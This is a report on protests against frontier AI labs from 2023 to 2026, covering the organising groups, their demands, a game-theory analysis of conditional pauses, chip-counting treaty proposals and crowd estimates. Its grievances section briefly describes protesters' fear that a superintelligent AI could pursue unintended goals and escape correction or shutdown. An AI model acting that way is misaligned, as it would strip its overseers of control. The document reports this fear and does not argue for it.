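# Public protests against frontier AI labs: tactics, goals and what they have achieved

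## What these protests are and who organises them

Since 2023, activists in Europe and North America have marched on, picketed, blockaded and fasted outside the offices of frontier AI labs, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their usual targets are OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also frontier labs. Most of the protesters want a pause, meaning a halt to training more capable models while existing models stay in use. The larger marches of early and mid-2026 drew a few hundred people each, which is small compared with protests for other causes. But the movement has broadened, and in autumn 2026 several large American climate, consumer and civil-rights organisations signed a demand to freeze AI development.

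A protest against an AI lab is collective public action aimed at a developer and meant to be noticed. People gather outside its offices, block the entrance, hold hunger strikes nearby, or stop buying from it or working for it. Lobbying, by contrast, happens mostly out of sight, in meetings and letters to officials. PauseAI US, an American campaign group, counts 194 meetings with lawmakers so far. An open letter gathers signatures and asks little else of signatories. A recent example is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. A lawsuit puts the dispute before a judge. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five developers from building and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane'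 AI*.

The same organisation often does several of these things, so the distinction applies to actions rather than groups, and it can be hard to draw. On 20 October 2026, campaigners held walkouts in about 50 American cities and campuses. The San Francisco rally was a protest against a lab because it took place outside OpenAI's office, though the campaigners addressed their demand to Congress. The Denver rally was strictly a protest about AI policy. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that campaigners there stood outside the state's Public Utilities Commission and asked for a moratorium and limits on data centres.

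### Two sets of grievances

One complaint concerns existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Engineers train a frontier model instead of writing it line by line, and they cannot fully explain how it produces its outputs. The labs are racing to build superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Protesters fear that such a system could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody could then correct it or switch it off. They think competition makes this worse, because a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others. Much of their evidence comes from inside the labs. Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, reproduces a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within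 a decade above 10%. Some activists are much more pessimistic. *The people fighting back against an AI future*, an October 2026 feature in the magazine Huck, profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student in Leicester who has put her degree on hold to campaign because she thinks extinction could come within two years.

The other complaint is about harm that people already feel or expect soon. Workers and students fear for their jobs. Artists and writers object that companies scraped their work without permission, and Huck adds the poorly paid and often traumatising work of the people who help to train the models. Action Network's *Unplug AI Week of Action* called rallies at the New York offices of OpenAI, Amazon and Google in September 2026 over data centres' effects on energy bills, water supplies and demand for fossil fuels. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations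 unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026), groups of technology workers also opposed the Pentagon's demands that AI companies drop safety guardrails, and refused to let their labour serve war or mass surveillance.

Campaigners have tended to fall into a "safety" camp and an "ethics" camp along these lines, as Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* observed when the two marched together in London in February 2026. Both camps can agree on slowing down, but it is less clear that they can agree on a remedy. A pause on training would leave every existing model running, so it would do little for an illustrator whose pictures are already in the training data or a town that shares its water with a data centre. A moratorium on local data centres, meanwhile, would not necessarily stop a lab from training its next model elsewhere.

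### From an open letter to a protest movement

The demand for a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Timnit Gebru and other critics said it focused on science-fiction scenarios and neglected present harms. The London marchers were still trying to bridge roughly the same division three years later. No lab paused in response to the letter, which had asked for a great deal when its signatories had no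 way to press for it.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, wanted to apply some pressure, so he put his job as head of a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group took its name from the letter and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a report for the magazine Fortune. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, has become PauseAI's largest single funder.

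Other groups followed, with different aims and different views of how far a protester may go.

| Group | Start | Aim | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023, Utrecht | A treaty that halts frontier training until developers can do it safely | Legal protest, lobbying, email campaigns |
| PauseAI UK | Began as a division of PauseAI | The same treaty, with Britain as a convener | Legal marches, work with members of parliament |
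| PauseAI US | First protest in 2023 | A pause | Legal protest and lobbying; no law-breaking |
| Stop AI | 2024, San Francisco Bay Area | A ban on artificial general intelligence | Non-violent law-breaking, including blockades |
| Pull the Plug | Late 2025, UK | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches and public assemblies |
| Stop the AI Race | Marching by March 2026, San Francisco | A promise from each lab's chief executive to pause if the others do | Marches between lab offices |
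| QuitGPT | Early 2026, US | Fewer paying users for ChatGPT | Consumer boycott |
| Evitable | — | An end to the race to superintelligence | Public campaigning, support for walkouts |
| Irreplaceable | August 2026, US | A freeze now, federal law by 2030 | Walkouts, rallies, electoral pressure |

### PauseAI and its national bodies

PauseAI began as a group of volunteers and became a registered non-profit foundation in February 2024. In an undated tally, it reports more than 2,000 members on its Discord chat server and over 100 volunteers. People can join with a click, so many of those members may not be active. By mid-2026 the group claimed more than fifteen national chapters. It had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, and in June 2026 its leaders told prospective donors that the group's money would last only until October.

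The chapters form a federation. Each adopts the same core positions and code of conduct, and the international body can withdraw a chapter's permission to use the name. PauseAI UK, directed by Joseph Miller, costs around £100,000 a year to run. It relied on the international body for that money until mid-2026, when it had to start raising its own.

PauseAI US is separate from the federation, with its own leadership and budget. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded it and still runs it. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore gave donors an earlier budget that put salaries at $260,000 a year, and Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a grant of $200,000. Elmore describes lobbying and protest as two ways to show elected officials that the will exists not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of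 intellectual work. By its own count, the group has also generated over 5,000 calls and emails to lawmakers. That figure measures effort and does not show whether any lawmaker changed course.

### The 2024 split over breaking the law

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter both took part in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use civil disobedience, which is open, non-violent law-breaking meant to change a law, a policy or a company's conduct, usually by people who accept arrest. PauseAI rejects that outright, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Reichstadter already had a long record of such actions, including climbing to the top of a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

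The quarrel reflects two different ideas of what a protest is for. PauseAI's leaders see a march as a way to show politicians that some voters care. They want several hundred ordinary, orderly people to turn out, and think anything that makes the crowd look criminal or eccentric undermines the message. Stop AI's founders wanted to disrupt the companies' work. In a press release for a sit-in at OpenAI's gate in October 2024, the group said that a small number of people could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. An organiser who reposted the release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) expected less. He or she thought a small blockade would be a nuisance to the company and draw public attention, but that many other communities would then be needed. This seems much more plausible, since a few dozen people can close an entrance for an afternoon but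 can hardly hold every site where a large company trains its models.

The disagreement was never about violence, which both groups forbid. Elmore respects the law, but her demands are strong. In an October 2026 interview with Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she made a case for jailing AI developers. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Five co-leaders now run it, and one told Goldman that it still concentrates on protests at lab headquarters in San Francisco.

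### The newer campaigns

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, leads Stop the AI Race. Its single demand is that the head of every major lab "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development if every other major lab" credibly does the same. This is known as a conditional pause. But Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) found concerns about rents, job cuts and the environment, as well as extinction, among the roughly 400 people who marched in San Francisco in July 2026.

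Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. They want citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would deliberate on how companies should develop AI and make legally binding decisions. Transformer noted that climate and economic campaigners have asked for similar assemblies with little success. The group's main achievement so far is probably the London march it organised with PauseAI, which an estimated 300 people attended at its peak.

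QuitGPT asks customers to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, a tactic that does not need a crowd. Evitable, founded by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, campaigns against the race to superintelligence and partnered with Stop the AI Race on the October walkout.

### Irreplaceable and its partners

Irreplaceable, which organised that walkout, is the newest of the groups and has the widest alliances. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded the climate organisation 350.org and later worked at the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026). *Freeze AI Now* (2026), a report by the local broadcaster KQED, described the founders as climate activists and leaders of civil-rights organisations and national labour unions. The group sums up its aims as "a say" (public control over where AI goes), "a stake" (a fair share of the economy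 it produces) and "a slowdown" (a bar on systems that pose existential risks). Irreplaceable combines both sets of grievances, which PauseAI has mostly avoided doing.

The walkout page lists eighteen partners, including the climate groups Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, the consumer organisation Public Citizen, the Women's March, the Asian American civil-rights group 18 Million Rising and several youth organisations. National Nurses United is the only labour union among them, so unions seem to have a smaller role in the coalition than the description of its founders suggests. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI is on the list. Despite the long list of partners, KQED counted only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI on the day.

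Irreplaceable's funding has drawn suspicion. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that the group names no donors, pays organisers $2,000 a week, and shares a strategist, Jeremy Ornstein, with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had described Irreplaceable as originating from that centre. Protos links the group to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk, and quotes a sceptic who accuses it of "astroturfing", or passing off a funded campaign as a popular one. Paid organisers are weak evidence of this, since unions and climate groups employ them too. So is the link to the centre, since veteran climate campaigners may well have taken up an idea that began at a safety organisation. The lack of named donors is a stronger objection, because outsiders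 who don't know who funds the group cannot tell how far its priorities are its members' own.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* runs from building a base in 2026 and a coalition in 2027, through the 2028 elections, to federal legislation in 2029 and binding rules by 1 January 2030. The schedule is sensible for an American legislative campaign, but it fits poorly with the slogan "Freeze AI Now", and even worse with the fears of activists who think there may be only two years left.

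### How protest could reach a lab

Activists have five ways to influence a lab's conduct. Company leaders could give in to public embarrassment, or use a protest to justify a promise that some of them already want to make. Staff could refuse certain work, speak out or resign, which would hurt the lab because experienced researchers are hard to replace. Customers could cancel subscriptions and contracts until the lost income or reputation outweighs what the company gains from the conduct they object to. Voters could come to care enough about AI to base their votes on it, as Irreplaceable hopes they will in 2028. Legislators could pass laws that bind every lab at once. PauseAI's leaders believe that some legislators already agree with them in private and are waiting for visible support from constituents before they act.

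## What protesters demand, and whether a conditional pause makes sense

Protesters' demands range from an overdue safety report, which one company could publish within a week, to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which would need nearly every government's support indefinitely.

| Demand | Group behind it | Who could grant it | How one would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a published safety promise | PauseAI UK | The company that made it | The company publishes what it promised |
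| Promise a conditional pause | Stop the AI Race | The chief executives of every major lab | Each makes a public commitment |
| Freeze AI until binding rules exist | Irreplaceable and its partners | Congress, or a state within its borders | A law halts development and an agency enforces it |
| A treaty, starting with the US and China | Stop the AI Race, PauseAI | Washington and Beijing, then other governments | Both ratify it and admit inspectors |
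| A permanent ban | Stop AI | Every government that could host a lab | Inspections that never end |

### What each demand would commit people to

PauseAI UK made the narrowest of these demands in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It accused the company of releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Sixty policymakers signed the letter, according to da Rui and Fournes's appeal to donors, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. This demand is easy to judge because the company itself agreed to the standard. But meeting it would not slow the race, since publishing safety information doesn't make a model less capable.

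Stop the AI Race asks chief executives to "publicly commit" to a conditional pause. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the July 2026 march because of that demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praised it as an objective that companies could conceivably meet, and wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

Much depends on how the demands and the labs' replies are worded. At a London march in February, PauseAI (2026) asked chief executives only to "publicly support" a pause, which Hassabis had already done in principle. Anthropic's research institute has since written that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if rivals verifiably did so too. Trazzi does not accept "expect" as a commitment, and he seems right, because a lab can wrongly predict its own behaviour without breaking its word.

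Even if every lab firmly promised to pause once the others did, they could all keep training for years, each truthfully saying it was waiting for the rest. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal aimed at lab employees, offers a way to avoid this. Staff would pledge to stop advancing AI models for at least K months, starting as soon as N colleagues at each frontier lab had signed. Stop the AI Race's demand doesn't specify what event would start the pause or which labs count.

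Irreplaceable's slogan, "Freeze AI Now", also leaves unclear what would end the freeze. In Colorado, Denver7 reported a demand for a freeze until regulations give the public a say in how people use AI. Organisers in Boston wanted one until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Congress could grant either demand, and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a temporary pause. But campaigners and senators could easily disagree about whether a law gave the public enough of a say. In September 2026 Trazzi called a march on City Hall to ask San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city. Even a willing mayor could do little, because the labs do most of their training in data centres elsewhere.

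Two months later, the group protested outside OpenAI and asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet at a summit in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, according to an Agence France-Presse report on the Greek news site Enikos. PauseAI's treaty would cover more. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control", so someone would have to decide when those conditions had been met. Stop AI avoids that decision by asking for a ban with no end date, and it sets a lower threshold, AGI. Inspectors could confirm that no one had broken the ban so far, but not that no one ever would.

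### Two labs deciding whether to pause

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but a company that slows alone risks defeat. That may be too gloomy, depending on how much one lab would gain by continuing while the others paused.

Suppose there are only two labs, and each must choose without seeing what the other does. The numbers below are illustrative and use an arbitrary scale meant to cover safety as well as profit. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

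| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability that Lab A assigns to Lab B pausing. Pausing is then worth 4p to Lab A on average, since it gets nothing if B races. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. So pausing is better only if 4p > 2 + p, that is, if p > 2/3. Both labs would rather pause together than race together, and neither would want to break a pause if it were sure the other was keeping it. They could still both race because each was only 60% confident that the other would pause.

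Real labs have more than one rival. Suppose a lab has four, each decides independently, and the pause fails if even one of them keeps racing. If each rival pauses with probability q, all four pause with probability q⁴. The lab should then pause only if q⁴ > 2/3, or q is above about 0.90. With nine rivals, which may be more realistic if Chinese developers are included, q must be above about 0.96. Assuming independence probably overstates the difficulty, because the labs watch one another, and a serious accident or a new law would influence them all in the same direction.

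If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Pausing is worth 4p, which is more only if p is greater than 2. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause, which makes this a true prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is a payoff of 4, where racing alone becomes as good as a shared pause.

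Whether a conditional pause would work depends a lot on what chief executives think winning the race would be like. If superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, as many of the protesters believe, a lab gains very little by building it first. An executive who trusts his own lab's safety work more than his rivals' will see more to gain, as will one who is thinking about money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Da Rui and Fournes think some leaders stay in the race only because they believe it is inevitable, while others are reckless and will stop only if a treaty binds them.

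A lab that is behind might value a shared pause at less than 4, because the pause would keep it behind. If it valued the pause at 3 or less, it would race whatever its rivals did, even in the first version of the game.

A conditional promise helps because a lab that pauses only when it can see its rivals pausing never ends up with 0, the worst outcome. It gets 4 if they pause and 2 if they don't. A lab that refuses to promise gets 2 either way, as long as its rivals' promises are conditional too. On these numbers, it makes sense to promise even if racing alone is worth 5.

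The difficulty comes after both labs have paused, when one could secretly restart and collect the 5. Suppose that inspectors would catch it with probability d, and that its rival would then resume too, leaving both with 2. Cheating is worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, which is less than the 4 for honest pausing if d is above 1/3, a standard that doesn't seem very demanding. If inspectors caught the cheating lab so late that it kept a lead and got 3.5 instead of 2, d would have to be above 2/3. The case for a conditional pause therefore depends heavily on how well and how quickly the labs could check on each other.

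### Whether a promise is worth anything

A chief executive risks very little by agreeing to a pause that may never come. When more than a thousand AI company employees and leaders called for a way to slow down in July 2026, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky answered, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* listed this charge of bad faith among the main objections. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Altman and Musk agreed within days, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reported, though Musk's whole endorsement was "Dario is right".

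The game partly supports the critics. A lab that intends to race still does better if its rival pauses, so it would make the same promise as an honest lab, and its rivals would learn little from it. Trazzi answers that agreement has to come first. He told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that he thought campaigners could enforce a pause once everyone had agreed to one.

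A public promise could also raise the penalty for cheating. Suppose a lab that broke its promise lost 2 points through resignations, lost contracts or lawsuits. Racing alone would then be worth 3 instead of 5, and pausing could again be the better choice. This seems plausible for a promise with a start date and a definition of what must stop. It is much less plausible for Altman's statement that "we need to pace the frontier", because it is hard to see how anyone could catch him breaking it.

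### Checking compliance by counting chips

A company could announce a pause and keep training in secret. The labs know this, and Fortune (2026) reported that they want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

Most proposals for doing so rely on hardware. Software is easy to copy and hide, but a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and consume a lot of power. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. An authority that knew where the chips were could limit the computation that goes into any one model. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft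 of such a limit, with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has worked the idea out in much more detail. It published a draft agreement between the United States and China in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, sets out the fifteen articles in brief. Article I, which MIRI modelled on the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids members to develop superintelligence or let anyone else do so on their territory. The numbers come in later articles:

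- Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP they would need approval, and inspectors could watch the run and halt it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP nobody could train at all. Further training of an existing model would have to stop at 10²³.
- Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

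This proposal is stricter than a pause. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling, so any new model would have to use far less computation than those. The restrictions could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), the full version of the proposal, would lift them only after alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) had built up a record of success over years.

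MIRI's draft only partly resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons and called on all others to forgo them. The draft would instead bind the two leading AI powers first. Its inspection rules draw more on START I, the 1991 American–Soviet arms treaty, and on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that counting chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so inspectors would have to lower their limits at the same rate for the limits to stay as strict. After three years, the limit of 16 chips would have shrunk by a factor of 27, to less than one chip. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find violations. Research is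 much harder to check than a building full of hardware. The thresholds are also uncertain. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders, describes its numbers as guesses.

These problems look manageable for a pause of a year or two. The labs could also begin a pause without a treaty. Altman has promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, and an outsider with that access would presumably notice a very large training run.

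### China and other states that might defect

The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Trump has rejected a slowdown for much the same reason. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, argues more broadly that a moratorium would require every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that each would have a strong incentive to defect. It adds that even if inspectors caught a large state cheating, the others could not make it stop.

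The protesters accept much of this. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the November rally, told Agence France-Presse that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States does, China gets ahead. PauseAI never asks for a unilateral pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think a deal between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

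Whether China would sign remains in dispute. Da Rui and Fournes point to a Communist Party meeting in 2024 that called for AI oversight systems, and to a 2025 Chinese safety framework that added loss of control to its list of risks. They also mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres. Euronews (2026) found that China publicly leans towards openness, with companies releasing models that anyone can download. No treaty could recall those models. Official statements of concern require little commitment in either Beijing or San Francisco, so this evidence probably shouldn't change anyone's view much in either direction.

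MIRI's paper concedes that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. It suggests that the two countries first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

Enforcement would be easier against a small country than a large one. Under the draft, members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the site. But the United States and China would run the governing council by unanimous consent, so either could presumably block a decision against itself. If one of them cheated, the other's realistic response would be to start training again. The same threat kept the two labs from cheating in the game, but it works only if each side would discover a violation early. The Internet Governance Project doubts that better inspection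 technology would achieve this, because the harder problem is persuading rival states to commit to an institution that may take away an advantage.

### How much surveillance a pause would need

The same group thinks that an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, answers this objection in defence of Plan A, a separate proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Alexander compares this with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance to doctors and pharmacists but have not produced a police state. Ordinary people would keep their laptops and phones, since training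 one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's consumer devices, linked together.

He admits to real drawbacks. The chip industry, now about as regulated as the average American industry, would become one of the most heavily regulated. Governments might eventually have to tax consumer electronics or require changes to the chips in them, and companies could no longer train new models for free public download.

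This is a good answer for chips, but a weaker defence of MIRI's draft, under which officials would also monitor what researchers work on. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They accept that a government could abuse such powers, but argue that without an agreement one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may well find that convincing. The Internet Governance Project disputes that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful system, so from its point of view the surveillance would be a serious intrusion to protect against something unlikely to happen.

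### One demand or many

Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand", and they worry that it could drift off course or turn against technology in general. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a broader base may be the only way for AI safety campaigners to get what they want. The climate movement offers a precedent. It brought different groups together by linking long-term risk to immediate harms such as traffic pollution, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* noted.

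Broad coalitions seem to bring in more organisations. Thirteen groups joined the July march in San Francisco, and Trazzi relayed Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups such as data-centre opponents. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* reports that the October walkout, which had many partners and grievances, reached more than 50 American cities. Stop the AI Race had announced rallies in only about 20 cities worldwide for its treaty demand in November.

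It is less clear that they bring more people to any one place. The October walkout drew far fewer protesters to OpenAI's office than the July march, which had a single demand. The comparison is rough, since the walkout was on a Tuesday and the march was on a Saturday.

The protesters' demands became less clear. In Denver the call for a freeze became a demand about data centres. In Boston the president of the teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech". At a September rally outside an OpenAI event, activists wanted the company to drop its contracts with the military and with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and to sign a pledge to protect the midterm elections. KALW's *'CloseAI* (2026), a programme about the rally, featured Trazzi alongside tenant, climate and Arab-American organisers. Even in July, when the official demand was a conditional pause, Financial Express (2026)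 described marchers as calling for more regulation and for companies to restrict all new training.

A long list of demands also lets labs and governments choose which ones to meet. OpenAI could sign the election pledge and Colorado could restrict data centres, and some of the protesters would get what they wanted while the labs trained their next models. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* questioned whether groups with such different fears could form an effective coalition.

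The July march suggests that organisers can partly avoid this difficulty by inviting everyone but making only one demand. Sloan came because the demand was clear, and the data-centre campaigners came even though meeting it would not solve their own problem. Organisers can probably repeat this as long as their partners are content to march on those terms.

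## The record of marches and rallies, and how the crowds are counted

Lawful protests against AI developers have grown from a handful of people in 2023 to several hundred, and perhaps a thousand, in London in November 2026. Growth has been much clearer in London than in San Francisco. Most of the figures come from an organiser or a single reporter, so small differences between them are not reliable.

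### From 2023 to 2025

In spring 2023 Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, and a fellow campaigner, Alistair Stewart, set up a table outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London. They handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* (2025). PauseAI's list of past protests includes an action at DeepMind on 19–22 May 2023 and another at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The Brussels protest outside Microsoft on 23 May was therefore probably PauseAI's third action, although the group elsewhere describes it as its first public one. Five people attended, according to Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*.

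The list has fifteen protests up to February 2024. Several addressed governments rather than companies, including those in Parliament Square, at the United Nations building in New York and at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In October 2023 campaigners called simultaneous protests in seven places in six countries. In a comment under the announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, someone who went to the San Francisco protest estimated that 30 to 40 people came. The commenter already knew about 80% of them from the Bay Area's AI safety and effective altruist circles, so the protest drew few people who weren't already convinced.

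Dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI in February 2024 as employees left for the evening, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported that PauseAI organised protests in thirteen countries that May, a week before an AI summit in Seoul. The London protest, outside the government's science department, drew about 20 people, according to a Wired article excerpted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*. A protest in Parliament Square in February 2025 was about the same size.

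On 30 June 2025 PauseAI members staged a mock trial outside DeepMind, accusing Google of not delivering the safety testing it had promised. PauseAI (2025) called it the group's "biggest protest yet", and Transformer later put the attendance at a few dozen. The group had brought about 60 volunteers from around the world to a training conference in London that month, according to its review, *One year of PauseAI UK*. One protester told Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, that he had flown in from Philadelphia. A good part of the crowd was probably committed activists rather than Londoners who had heard about the protest.

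### 2026: from lab offices to Downing Street

The march on 28 February 2026 was several times larger. It went from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta and Google DeepMind, and briefly stopped traffic on a main road. *One year of PauseAI UK* attributes half the crowd to each of the two organisers, PauseAI and Pull the Plug. Within days, a "small throng" protested against military uses of AI outside OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

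Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march on 21 March. Nearly 200 people, including academics and former lab employees, walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and then xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). In July the group held a larger march past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though reporters disagreed about its size.

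On 17 September the group began its march at OpenAI and Anthropic as before but finished at City Hall, where marchers asked for a local emergency declaration. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* put the turnout at "dozens". The technology conference Dreamforce had brought about 43,000 people to the city that week. KTVU's *Artificial intelligence debate top of mind for Salesforce Dreamforce attendees* (2026) quotes Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, telling a reporter that "the next step is bodies in the street".

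For Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October, the number of places is easier to find than the number of people. Before the day, FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* put the number at more than 50 college campuses, citing only the organiser. KQED then reported 50 cities and campuses combined, and UA.News reported more than 50 cities. It is not clear whether anyone checked how many of the planned walkouts took place. Neither Boston 25 News nor Denver7 gave a crowd size for the rallies they covered. If each of 50 sites had drawn two dozen people, the number KQED counted at OpenAI, the national total would have been about 1,200, but campus walkouts could easily have been much larger or smaller.

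November was the busiest month. On the 11th, parents, pupils and teachers rallied outside Google's New York headquarters and in six other cities against the company's AI products in schools. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) described a family event with librarians' slogans and children drawing pictures, but gave no crowd count. Three days later, Stop the AI Race called rallies in about 20 cities for a treaty between the United States and China. Agence France-Presse's report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, counted about 150 people in San Francisco and included an organiser's claim of about 100 in Paris. Zougla.gr (2026) also noted a march in New York.

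PauseAI UK marched in London on 21 November and rallied outside the prime minister's residence in Downing Street. A correspondent for TASS, the Russian state news agency, put the crowd at about 1,000, most of them young, according to *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»* ("Put AI on pause") in the regional newspaper Подмосковье сегодня. Yeni Şafak, which used interviews by the Turkish agency Anadolu, reported only "hundreds". ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) also gave roughly 1,000 but cited no source, so it may be repeating someone else's estimate. A crowd of 800 or 900 would roughly fit both "hundreds" and "about 1,000", but if only 400 people came, the TASS estimate was far too high.

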